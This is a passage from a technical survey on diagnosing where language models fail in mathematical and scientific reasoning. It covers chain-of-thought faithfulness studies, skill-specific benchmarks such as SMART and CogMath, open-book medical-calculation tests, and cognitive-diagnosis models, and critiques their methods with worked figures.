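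A model's written steps often don't show when it reached its answer, at least on easy questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through a trace. They compared these predictions with those another model made from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly requires recall, the classifiers could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The contrast was weaker in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B.

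Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. At some point, often within a single step, the model settles on an answer, and later steps no longer change that answer's probability. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. If the first wrong step comes after that point, it is a real error in the text but probably did not cause a wrong answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model had internally settled on one answer but its written derivation reached a different value. The model then wrote that its result matched none of the options.

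There is also good evidence that models can rely on their written steps to reach an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) interrupted two small Qwen 2.5 models as they solved grade-school problems and asked for an immediate answer. On problems they eventually solved, the models gave the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for traces in which a model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so, a sign that the real calculation happened outside the written steps. It found none except where the model had probably seen the question in training.

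Theron's main experiment supports the same conclusion. Four open models of up to 15 billion parameters rated their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. The ratings did not help locate errors, since they averaged 95% or more at the step where the first error occurred. But when Theron changed the rating at that step to 10%, the models reached the right answer 4 to 23 percentage points more often than when it was 95%. The written rating therefore influenced the steps that followed, even though the models' own ratings had not reflected the error.

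For a profile, this probably means that first errors in long derivations and arithmetic deserve more trust than first errors in recall or formula choice, where a model may settle on an answer first and write the justification afterwards. The evidence comes mainly from open models, whose activations researchers can access, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends checking more directly by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the trace that ended with 0.49 mL/min, one could replace the 134 with 1.52 and let the model continue. If it still answered 0.49, the missing conversion in the written solution would not have caused that answer.

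## Testing each dimension with its own task

A trace may not show how a model reached its answer, so some researchers give models a separate task for each dimension and score only the results. A model that fails the arithmetic task then counts as weak at arithmetic, whatever it writes in its full solutions. This works only if the task tests arithmetic and little else.

### Four tasks from one word problem

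Hou and colleagues built their benchmark, SMART, from 2,000 "seed" problems in seven existing collections. The easiest are primary-school word problems and the hardest come from AIME, an American high-school competition. The team kept only problems that need at least two steps, have a single numerical answer and suit a solver program.

In one of them, a container ship leaves a pier, and an aircraft carrier sets off after it 4 hours later at 30 miles per hour. The carrier catches up after 8 hours. What was the container ship's average speed? The carrier covered 240 miles and the ship took 12 hours over the same distance, so the answer is 20 miles per hour. SMART has four tasks based on this problem:

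- understanding: the model sorts the question into a template, with slots for the situation, the goal, the known and unknown quantities, the relationships between them and any irrelevant details, such as the name of the pier. Two judge models rate from 1 to 100 how closely the result matches a version that GPT-4.1 wrote.
- reasoning: the model restates the problem in SMT-LIB, a formal language for equations and other constraints, and a program called Z3 solves it. The model passes if Z3 gets 20.
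- arithmetic: the model receives the bare equations, a = 30, b = 8, c = 4, d = b + c, e = (ab)/d, and has to find e.
- reflection and refinement: the model receives a worked solution with a planted error and has to say which of six types of error it is. If it names the right type, it then has to correct the solution.

These correspond roughly to extraction, derivation, arithmetic and checking. SMART has no tasks for recall, formula choice or unit handling, which matter less in word problems that supply most of the facts.

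The benchmark's overall measure, the All-Pass Score, is the share of seed problems on which a model scores at least 90 for understanding and passes the other three tasks. The table shows results for GPT-5 (a leading model of 2025), GPT-4o (mid-range) and Llama 3.1 8B (weak). The "final answer" column gives each model's results on the seed problems when it solves them in the ordinary way.

| Model | Understanding | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Reflection and refinement | Final answer | All-Pass |
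|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 98.5 | 66.9 | 94.5 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 64.5 | 45.6 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6 | 9.1 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 2.7 |

The understanding task hardly separates the models, since 21 of the 22 scored between 93 and 96. Hou and colleagues describe Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as strong on meaning but weak on computation because it came first in understanding and last in arithmetic, though its lead in understanding was only 0.6 points.

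Reflection and refinement is GPT-5's weakest dimension by far, mostly because it misidentifies the type of error. GPT-5 named the right type 72% of the time, then repaired 93% of the solutions it had diagnosed correctly. The planted errors are random edits to the text: a changed number or operator, a deleted, duplicated or inserted sentence, or two sentences swapped. A duplicated sentence is hardly a mathematical mistake. A model also fails if it spots an error but mislabels its type. Some edits can be caught by proofreading alone. In one published example, the altered "104 − 54" is next to an untouched note showing the original calculation, 180 − 54 = 126.

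Llama 3.1 8B named the right type 8.8% of the time. The six types are about equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would score about 17%. Llama probably failed partly because it did not answer in the required format.

The All-Pass Score depends heavily on this task, because a model cannot pass all four tasks more often than it passes the hardest one. Yet six of the 22 models have a published All-Pass Score higher than their score for reflection and refinement, which should be impossible by definition. The largest excess is only 2.8 points, but the scores are evidently less exact than their two decimal places suggest.

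### Nine versions of the same problem

*CogMath* also counts a problem as mastered only if the model passes every test, but most of its tests are altered versions of the problem. In one problem, Ali starts with $21, receives half of Leila's $100, and ends up with $71. *CogMath*'s nine dimensions fall into three stages.

| Stage | Dimension | Version of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Paraphrase | New names and wording |
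| Comprehension | Disrupted sentences | The words of each clause in random order |
| Comprehension | Missing condition | Ali starts with "some money" |
| Comprehension | Redundant condition | Ali counts his money twice beforehand |
| Solving | Analogy | A similar story about comic books |
| Solving | New numbers | $30 and $120 |
| Solving | Redefined knowledge | "Half" now means one third |
| Summary | Intermediate step | The model explains one step of the solution |
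| Summary | Backward reasoning | Ali ends with $71, so how much did Leila have? |

GPT-4 wrote most of the versions, checked them and supplied any new reference answers. The team then tested seven models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 solved 95.4% of the original problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but mastered only 67.1% of them. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it solved 75.8% and mastered 39.3%. DeepSeek-R1, which the team tested later, solved 98.2% of the MATH problems and mastered 44.8%. The team concluded that ordinary benchmarks overestimate models' mathematical abilities by 30 to 40%. The weakest models had the most trouble with comprehension, while stronger ones did worst at the solving stage, mainly because of redefined knowledge.

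In two of the dimensions, the problem has its words scrambled or a condition removed, and the model should reply that it has no solution. However, any answer other than the original one counts as a pass, so a model can pass by making a mistake. On MATH, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on both dimensions, with 67% against 59% for scrambled words and 70% against 60% for missing conditions. A model that works out what the scrambled words must have meant fails, although this might be considered good comprehension. The missing-condition test is fairer, because a model that still answers $71 must be guessing or repeating a memorized answer.

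Small faults in the tests also add up, because a model must pass all nine. Human reviewers found that 95 to 99% of the altered problems tested what they should, depending on the dimension. They also checked the reference answers for four dimensions and found 95 to 99% of them correct. If the faults are independent, only about 71% of problems have no fault anywhere. A good model can often pass despite a fault, so it could score above 71%. But that figure is close enough to GPT-4's 67.1% on GSM8K that faulty tests could account for a good part of the drop.

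### Separate items for separate skills

Another option is to drop the shared seed problem and look for items that each need only one skill. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, searched public collections for such items and checked them by hand. Their benchmark covers five "atomic" behaviours: calculation, enumeration (listing every case that meets some conditions), simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval, and diagnosis (finding the error in an altered solution). It tests each behaviour in mathematics, science, coding and tasks that need little reasoning, with 50 to 200 items per combination.

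Bai and colleagues used the benchmark to compare two ways of training Alibaba's Qwen3 models on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for correct final answers. Profiles were fairly even after reinforcement learning but jagged after fine-tuning. On mathematics, the fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters scored about three times as high as the original model in diagnosis but lower than it in enumeration and simulation. The comparison rests mostly on the shapes of plots. With 50 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so some of the smaller dips may be noise.

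Even these items are not purely atomic. One fact-retrieval item asks for the capacitance of a long cylindrical capacitor with radii of 1 mm and 5 mm and a length of 0.5 m. The model has to recall the formula, handle the units, and do the arithmetic. In the mathematics items, Bai and colleagues partly solve this problem by posing each question both with and without the name of the theorem it requires. The difference between the two scores is a better measure of recall than either score alone.

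### When the answer format changes the score

Bai and colleagues tell the models to reason step by step. Under SMART's arithmetic prompt, models must be concise and put the final answer, without formulas, in square brackets. On this task, GPT-4o scored 45.6% and Phi-4, which has only 14 billion parameters, scored 96.5%.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o gave the answer straight away and Phi-4 wrote out its working first. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says the model is poor at following detailed format instructions and sometimes gives long answers even to simple problems, and both weaknesses would have helped it here. Only the models' raw outputs could confirm this, but the scores are consistent with it. Fourteen of the 22 models scored above 94% on arithmetic, and the other eight scored 62% or less. If the task measured skill alone, some models would probably have scored in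 between.

GPT-4o also solved more of the full word problems (57.7%) than of the bare equations, although solving the full problem includes the same arithmetic. The 57.7% is suspiciously low, because SMART draws on GSM8K, MATH and easier sets, and the older GPT-4 scored 95.4% on GSM8K and 75.8% on MATH in the CogMath study.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe this kind of problem in terms of task demands, a term from developmental psychology for features of a test that make it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, rewriting sums as word problems changes the task demands of an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. In their experiments on analogies, trick questions, word prediction and grammar, extra demands lowered scores most for smaller or less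 trained models. A profile can therefore exaggerate how far a weak model is behind a strong one.

A low score on SMART's task would not explain errors in a model's traces. The task could be defended as a test of mental arithmetic, but a model does a different kind of arithmetic when it solves a problem with written working.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly measured how chain of thought (CoT), meaning written steps, affects arithmetic and formulation. One GSM8K problem asks how much someone earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. For the arithmetic task, the model calculates 12 × (50/60). For the formulation task, the pay is $x an hour and the time is y minutes, and the model writes the expression x × (y/60). Across four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, allowing written steps raised arithmetic scores by 58.7 points on average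 and formulation scores by only 6.7.

A single prompt instruction to write out the steps changed which dimension looked weaker for Llama 3 8B. Without written steps, the model scored 45.7% on formulation and at most 35% on arithmetic. With them, it scored 56.7% on formulation and at least 65% on arithmetic. The arithmetic limits follow from its gain of 64.8 points.

The number of steps in a problem also matters. On SVAMP, where each problem needs only one operation, even the smallest models did well on arithmetic without writing out their steps, often better than they did on formulation.

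Worked examples in the prompt can also change how models compare. SMART's prompts include three examples, and Hou and colleagues tested three models without them. Removing the examples reversed the order of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on reflection and refinement. GPT-4.1's score fell from 59.9% to 37.1%, while o4-mini's fell only from 55.1% to 51.2%.

Hou and colleagues' main practical evidence for their diagnoses comes from using prompts to correct the weaknesses they identified. They treated arithmetic as Qwen2.5-72B's weak point, although its score for reflection and refinement was slightly lower (33.9%, against 35.6% for arithmetic). Their arithmetic prompt told the model to solve the problem, then redo the calculation it was least certain about. Final-answer accuracy rose by 11.77 points, from 41.05% to 52.82%. A similar prompt raised a GLM model's accuracy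 by 2.15 points, while prompts aimed at reasoning raised Mistral Small's by 0.6 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 1.3.

The gain for Qwen is large, but the prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning steps and calculations. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this alone would help, since three smaller Qwen2.5 models gained about 60 points on full problems when they wrote out their steps. A fair test would need a second prompt that also asked for written steps but targeted a different dimension, and Hou and colleagues report none for Qwen. Missing steps also can't fully explain Qwen's errors, because even with written steps it solved only 52.8% of the problems, against Phi-4's 89.6%. The automatic answer matching may also have rejected some correct answers.

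### Whether solver code measures reasoning

SMART's reasoning task has the opposite problem for some models, because it removes work they would normally do. Z3 does the arithmetic, which probably explains why GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% on this task but only 59.3% on final answers. Z3 also rearranges equations. In the earlier block-and-spring problem, a model could state mgh = ½kx² and leave Z3 to solve for x, so the task would not reveal that a model always forgets to take the square root.

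For other models, the formal language is an obstacle. Mistral Small solved 78% of the problems in the ordinary way but encoded only 29% of them successfully. Hou and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that language models seldom use SMT-LIB, but they argue that the difficulty lies in finding the right line of reasoning, not in the notation. To test this, they gave five models a correct worked solution to translate into SMT-LIB and compared the results with those from encoding the question directly.

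| Model | From a correct solution | From the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.6% | 73.3% |
| o4-mini | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 91.5% |

The check shows that these five models know the notation well enough. But all five are strong models, so the check is little evidence that Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 9.1% on the reasoning task, knows it too. Translating a finished solution is also easier than encoding a question, since the solution already names each quantity in order and includes the answer.

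The check also doesn't support the explanation about reasoning in every case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered 93.5% of the problems in ordinary language, so it could evidently find the reasoning. If it had solved each problem that way first and then translated its solution, it would have passed about 90% of the time (0.935 × 0.963), but it scored 74.2%. The 16-point gap seems to come from having to plan the solution and write the formal version at the same time, which the ordinary problem does not require.

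The grading is also loose in that Hou and colleagues compare only Z3's result with the answer key, since a problem can have many equivalent encodings. A model could work out the answer to the ship problem first, write a single line setting the speed to 20, and pass.

### Whether passing the parts predicts solving the whole

If the tasks measure what a model needs for the full problem, it should usually solve the problems whose parts it passes and fail the others. For five models, Hou and colleagues counted how often success on the reasoning and arithmetic tasks coincided with a correct final answer. Their counts give these rates for three of them:

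| Model | Passed both tasks | Solved the problem after passing both | Solved the problem after failing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 80% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 94% | 88% |

Results on the separate tasks predict well whether o4-mini solves the full problem, though this must be partly because a hard problem is hard in any format. They predict almost nothing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 88% of the problems on which it had failed at least one of the tasks.

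Hou and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the right answer but fails a part may have used a shortcut, so final-answer accuracy overstates its ability. That may be true of some problems, but nearly all of Claude's failures were on the reasoning task, and its results in the translation check suggest that this task understates its ability. Checking Claude's ordinary solutions to the problems it failed to encode would help settle this. If the written steps were sound, its weakness would be in writing solver code rather than in mathematical reasoning.

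## Removing or changing one demand at a time

A separate task tests a dimension outside the full problem, and a step label depends on how a grader reads the trace. Researchers can avoid both difficulties by keeping the whole problem and changing one thing that it demands. The result is a simple difference:

effect of the change = accuracy on the changed items − accuracy on the original items

Comparing a model's answers before and after changing one demand doesn't rely on someone's judgement about why a solution failed, as labelling does. It can also settle cases that a trace leaves open. For example, if a model answers 0.49 mL/min and its working shows no units, it could have missed a conversion or misremembered a constant. If it failed to convert, stating the creatinine as 1.52 mg/dL instead of 134 µmol/L will fix the answer. If it thinks its formula takes µmol/L, it will convert 1.52 back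 to 134 and get 0.49 again.

The reasoning holds only if the demand is the only thing that changes. In most published experiments something else changes too, and the size of the reported effect often depends on what it is.

### Supplying the formula

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), Krohn-Grimberghe turned the benchmark of medical calculations into an open-book test by adding the calculator's specification to the prompt for each of 1,100 items. The specification gave the formula or scoring table, the inputs with their units, and any version notes. GLM-4.6V's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%; it is a mid-range model from Zhipu AI. The newer GLM-4.7, which attempted only 275 of the items, improved from 36.0% to 85.5%. Further instructions on which hospital visit to take values from and what order to work in made little difference (82.0% and 84.0%).

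GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model with search and other tools, then tried the 198 items that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the extra instructions, and solved 140. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the other 58 to faults in the benchmark's answers or grading and 29 to probable model errors, and left 10 undecided. The benchmark's difficulty therefore splits into about 30 percentage points for formula recall, 5 to 13 for arithmetic and 3 to 5 for extraction.

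Only the 30 points come from changing a demand. The arithmetic figure is based on the gap between GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 may have closed much of that gap by reading the patient notes better. The extraction figure is roughly what remained after GPT-5.2's attempt, so it includes faulty answers. Even the 29 probable model errors, 2.6% of the benchmark, are a mix of extraction and calculation failures.

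The 30 points probably include more than recall, because the specification also gave the unit for each input and the version of the formula that the benchmark expects. Giving the units helps with unit handling, although Krohn-Grimberghe forgot to add guidance on the conversions themselves. Giving the version helps because some calculators, such as the MELD score for liver disease, have several valid versions, and a model that correctly recalls a different one still fails.

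The prompt changed too. The model had to reason step by step and give an answer in the ordinary test, but in the open-book test it had to list every input with its value and unit, which may have improved extraction. A run with the new prompt but no specification would have shown the effect of the prompt alone.

Both models also had access to Python. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes used it in the ordinary test, which would explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7, by 16 points on that test. GLM-4.7 gained 49.5 points from the specification, so an estimate for formula recall based on that model would have been far above 30.

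The gain is weak evidence about how well models choose formulas, because many items state which formula to use, as the corrected sodium item does ("using the Hillier 1999 equation"). Wang and colleagues' search tool ranked the right formula first out of 785 at least 96% of the time, which suggests that most questions are similarly explicit. A test of formula choice would have to describe the patient, supply several formulas and let the model pick one.

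The answer key also contained errors. Krohn-Grimberghe compared the code for all 55 calculators with the original medical sources and lists 20 corrections. In one calculator, a misspelling ("liver_diease") kept liver disease from adding any points. In APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, two mismatched names removed the points for chronic illness. The code for another score gave the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66. At least one correction, which replaces an older MELD formula with a newer one, is an update rather than a fix for an error.

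Such faults can inflate an open-book gain. If the key contains a wrong formula, a model that recalls the right one loses the mark, while a model that copies the wrong one from the specification earns it. Krohn-Grimberghe graded against corrected code "where applicable" but took the specifications from the original benchmark, so on some items a model may have lost the mark by copying a wrong formula from the specification. A gain this large still makes it very likely that the models could not reproduce many of the formulas. But it is safer to attribute the 30 points to everything the open-book condition changed than to forgotten formulas alone.

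### Why two effects do not add up

Splitting failures into recall, arithmetic and extraction assumes that each dimension causes a fixed share of them. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why this assumption can be wrong. They measured accuracy with both the search tool and code, then removed each aid in turn. They don't name the model, but its score matches their result for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Their results for GPT-4o-mini with neither aid complete the table.

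| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 30.7% | 25.6% |
| With retrieval | 53.1% | 64.7% |

Retrieval and code together add 34 points. Adding retrieval first raises the score by 22 points, and adding code then raises it by another 12. Adding code first lowers the score by 5 points, and adding retrieval then raises it by 39. The improvement attributed to recall is therefore 22 or 39 points, depending only on the order. The 5-point loss may be partly due to a difference in prompts, because the code-only prompt also included an instruction to work out the relevant background before extracting values.

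Effects like these interact because an answer is right only if every step is right. Suppose a model gets the formula right half the time and the arithmetic right 80% of the time, and makes no other errors. If the two are independent, it solves 40% of the items. Using code to make the arithmetic perfect would raise this by only 10 points, to 50%, because the formula would still be wrong half the time. Perfect formulas would raise it by 40 points, to 80%. Fixing both would raise it by 60 points, to 100%, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

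Retrieval improved the rest of the solution as well as the formula. The formula step was right in 92.66% of solutions with retrieval and 46.49% without it. (The paper's text gives 7.34% for the second figure, but its table gives 46.49%, which also fits the paper's first-error rate.) When the formula was right, the rest of the solution was also right about 70% of the time with retrieval and 55% without (final accuracy divided by the formula step's accuracy). The formulas the model knew unaided were probably easier to use, which should have favored the solutions without retrieval.

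The error counts for Llama 3.1 8B show similar spillovers:

| Error type | Neither aid | Retrieval only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 204 | 107 | 181 | 83 |
| Incorrect extraction | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Missing variables | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |

Retrieval cut extraction errors by 29%, even though a formula doesn't contain the patient's values. The formula may show which values the model needs to look for, just as it may prompt the model to convert units. Alternatively, the judge model may count one fault several times. For example, if a garbled formula leaves out the patient's weight, the judge may record both a formula error and a missing variable. Giving the model a list of the inputs and their units, without the formula, would help distinguish these explanations.

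Running code on its own had the opposite side effect, raising extraction errors from 301 to 416 and missing variables from 308 to 430. Perhaps the model invented values or left out inputs it could not find because a program needs a definite value for every variable. Giving a model a tool can remove errors outside the dimension the tool was meant to fix, and it can also add new ones there.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

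About a third of the items that Wang and colleagues kept are scores, which award points for clinical findings, and the rest are equations. They also tested models with a worked example for the same calculator in the prompt. For GPT-4o, the two kinds of item responded differently:

| | Neither aid | Worked example | Retrieval and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 43.9% | 54.2% | 64.4% |
| Scores | 43.1% | 62.2% | 51.0% |

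The worked example contained the scoring rules and showed how to turn a patient's notes into points. For scores, this demonstration seems to have helped more than providing the rules and a calculator.

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate knowledge from its application. They started from Korean exam questions and listed the rules and facts each one required. A model then wrote new questions that needed the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. In the easier type, one rule is relevant and the model being tested has to judge whether the facts satisfy its condition. In the harder type, two or more rules seem to apply and the model has to decide which one governs the case. The bleeding patient in the MHRA's notice would make a question of the harder type.

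Without a written list of the knowledge, 20.4% of the new questions required outside knowledge even though the instructions forbade it, compared with 1.9% with the list. After automatic and human checks, 287 questions remained.

Kim and colleagues tested eight models on the new questions, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Thirty of the original questions led to new questions of both types, so the two types can be compared with the knowledge held fixed. Seven models did worse when rules competed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7%, and the Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7% to 21.7%. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 93.3% on both types.

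The team then supplied three relevant facts with each question. On questions with one relevant rule, every model except Aya Expanse 32B, an older multilingual model, now scored between 83.3% and 100%. On questions with competing rules, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Missing knowledge therefore explains most of the failures on one-rule questions, but many failures on competing-rule questions remain unexplained.

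Adding statements about how the facts relate to each other raised accuracy on the harder type by a further 2.9 to 15.3 points. Kim and colleagues interpret this gain as help with applying the facts. But some of it may come from added knowledge, since a typical relation is that one rule is the principle and another is the exception, which a student could also learn from a textbook.

The questions are also harder than a random sample would be. The team started from questions that at least two of three Korean models had failed, and a new question passed the automatic check only if a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set may reflect GPT-5-nano's particular weaknesses. Both new types of question went through the same filter, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the original questions.

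Filtering questions by model performance can create the effect a test is meant to measure. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) presents research questions under four conditions: alone, with the necessary concepts, with documents that contain those concepts, and with irrelevant documents mixed in. It includes a question only if a model failed it three times alone and solved it at least once, but not every time, with the concepts. This filter makes a large gap between those two conditions likely, so the gap does not show how often missing knowledge causes failures in general.

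The conditions with documents are more informative. Some models did worse with the full set of documents than with the question alone, so extra information can add the demand of finding the useful part. But the test also cut the middle out of very long inputs, which may have removed something the models needed.

### Supplying an intermediate result

Researchers can give a model part of the solution to a long derivation. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues collected 449 university problems, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering, and divided each reference solution into steps. Each step is a small question with an answer that a grader can check.

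One problem concerns two metal plates joined by a wire, with a slightly conducting slab filling the gap between them. Charge is spread evenly through the slab, and the task is to find the current in the wire. The solution has eleven steps, which include writing the current as the sum of two terms, relating the electric field to the charge, working out how the charge decays, and substituting the results. The two terms cancel, so the current is zero.

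Gao and colleagues studied the problems that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, had failed. For each step, they gave the model the original problem, the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the question for that step. It got roughly 80% to 90% of these steps right. They conclude that the model struggles to derive correct intermediate results and retain them over a long solution, and that individual steps are not the main obstacle.

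That conclusion doesn't follow from the step scores alone. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes eleven steps without an error only 17% of the time (0.85¹¹). A model could fail most of these problems through ordinary slips, with no special weakness in long solutions. The test also makes each step easier than it is in a full solution, because the model doesn't have to plan the step or produce the results that feed into it.

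Other conditions separate the effect of knowing the steps from the effect of knowing their results. The team gave Gemini the questions for some of the steps, with or without their answers, and asked for the final answer to the whole problem. Questions with answers always helped more than questions alone, especially around the middle of a solution. A single step with its answer helped nearly as much as a long series of questions without answers. Gemini apparently benefited less from knowing what to work out next than from having one correct result.

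But supplying a correct result replaces the work that leads up to it, as well as reminding the model of it. In the problem with the plates, the answer to the tenth step is already zero, so supplying it gives away the solution. These gains therefore can't show whether the model fails to derive results or derives them and then loses track of them. To test whether it loses track, one could let the model derive a result correctly, then repeat that result to it just before it needs it again.

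Gemini would probably have solved some of these problems on a second attempt without any help, because the team chose problems it had failed. This matters more for judging how much any kind of help improved its results overall than for comparing one kind with another.

The number of steps explains little about which problems Gemini failed. Among the problems without images, the reference solutions averaged 10.9 steps for the failed problems and 10.7 for the whole set. This suggests that the failed problems contain harder steps rather than just more steps. Gemini's own solutions averaged 12.2 steps. Gao and colleagues consider this inefficient and think it gives errors more chances to build up.

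### Changing the subject or the size of the problem

Another approach is to keep the steps the same and change the knowledge they require. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, used language models to write and check 144 pairs of science problems that differ in this way. In one pair, the model finds the pressure of a gas from the ideal gas law in one problem and the acidity of a solution from a formula for weak acids in the other. Both problems require it to recall a formula, substitute values and calculate.

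The team used the pairs to study what models gain from a reasoning mode, in which they think at length before answering. They compared a reasoning model or mode with a standard one in five cases. A problem counts as a gain if the reasoning version solves it and the standard version does not. Then

knowledge-dependence ratio = pairs with a gain on exactly one problem / pairs with a gain on at least one problem

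The idea is that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, while better use of knowledge may help with only one. Of the 69 pairs with a gain, 63 (91.3%) had it on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that, on short problems like these, reasoning modes mainly help models retrieve and use knowledge.

They also warn that the ratio is an upper bound, because better reasoning may show up only on the harder problem of a pair. If the standard model already solves the easier one, better reasoning can't improve that result, and the formula counts the pair as evidence of knowledge.

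Chance is an even bigger problem. The five comparisons, each covering 288 problems, produced 75 individual gains. If those gains had fallen on problems at random, two would seldom have landed in the same pair, and the ratio would have been about 97%. The observed ratio of 91.3% is therefore no evidence that the gains come from knowledge. Many of the gains may be noise, because losses nearly equaled gains in the two comparisons that switched a single model's reasoning mode on and off, with 20 losses and 21 gains for Qwen3-32B and 9 losses and 8 gains for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

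The two problems in a pair also don't always have the same structure. In one pair, the first problem asks for the speed of a liquid when a pipe widens from 2 cm to 3 cm in diameter, so the model has to square the ratio of the diameters. The other problem is about gas passing through a membrane and gives the areas directly, so no squaring is needed. In another pair, both problems depend on the same theorem from statistics. The published answer to both is 0.6247, but the second works out to about 0.878, so a model that calculates it correctly gets no credit.

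Computer-generated problems offer tighter control. The algebra generator in *Beyond Accuracy* raises one of its nine demands at a time and is designed to keep the others at their minimum. A computer algebra program checks every answer. For example, to test how many separate results a model can keep track of, the generator produces sums of 2 to 200 products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5.

All seven models tested, from Llama 3 8B to the much larger Qwen3 235B, scored 100% with up to 12 products, but their scores collapsed between 20 and 30. The paper attributes this to an architectural limit on working memory that greater size does not remove.

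A sum of 30 products is also longer than a sum of 12 and takes more operations. In the generator's notation, 20 products take 79 symbols, and on plain additions meant to test length alone, the models' scores began to diverge at about 75. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since plain additions had to exceed 201 symbols before all the models failed, while 30 products take only 119. But the models were told to solve the problems step by step, so they could have written each product down instead of holding it in memory. A shared cause in the set-up, such as a cap on response length, is worth checking for, since models of such different sizes all dropped to zero together.

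The paper states that each level had 50 problems, so every score should be a multiple of 2%, but several are 17% or 67%. Some levels may have had far fewer problems, which would make the exact points of collapse unreliable.

Even when a generator changes only one demand, models may meet it in different ways. To test counting, the generator creates problems that add the same number to itself up to 300 times. Llama 3 8B failed from 25 copies onwards, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was right at every length. The paper attributes this to Claude recognising the pattern and multiplying. Claude would still have had to count the copies, but multiplying would have avoided hundreds of additions, so the gap between the two models may reflect their choice of method as well as their ability to count.

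## Inferring skills from patterns of right and wrong answers

Cognitive diagnosis, a family of methods from educational testing, statistically estimates which skills each model has. It can use existing results on which models got which items right, whereas grading traces, writing separate tasks and changing one demand at a time all require new work on each solution or item. It also needs a Q-matrix, a table of zeros and ones that marks which skills each item requires. Because it doesn't use traces, it avoids the problem of whether the written steps show how the model got its answer.

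Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, trace the Q-matrix to Kikumi Tatsuoka's 1983 work, and DINA, the best-known formula that uses one, to a 2001 paper by Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma. They add that schools have seldom used these methods because experts had to build each Q-matrix by hand. Language models have revived interest in the methods, because public leaderboards hold the answers of thousands of models to thousands of items, and a language model can write the Q-matrix.

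### Two answers and four profiles

Take two versions of the creatinine item. Item 1 gives the creatinine in mg/dL, so it requires only recall of the formula. Item 2 gives it in µmol/L, so it requires recall and unit handling. (Both also require arithmetic, which this example ignores.) The Q-matrix is:

| | Recall | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 |

DINA stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it needs every skill that the item requires, hence the "and". The noise comes from two error rates. The slip rate, s, is the chance that a model with all the required skills still gets the item wrong. The guess rate, g, is the chance that a model lacking at least one of them gets it right. So

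P(right answer) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 if the model has every required skill and 0 otherwise.

Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.05 for both items, and the four possible profiles are equally likely at the start. A model gets item 1 right and item 2 wrong.

| Profile | P(item 1 right) | P(item 2 wrong) | Likelihood of both | Probability of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall without units | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 82% |
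| Recall and units | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Units only | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5% |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 5% |

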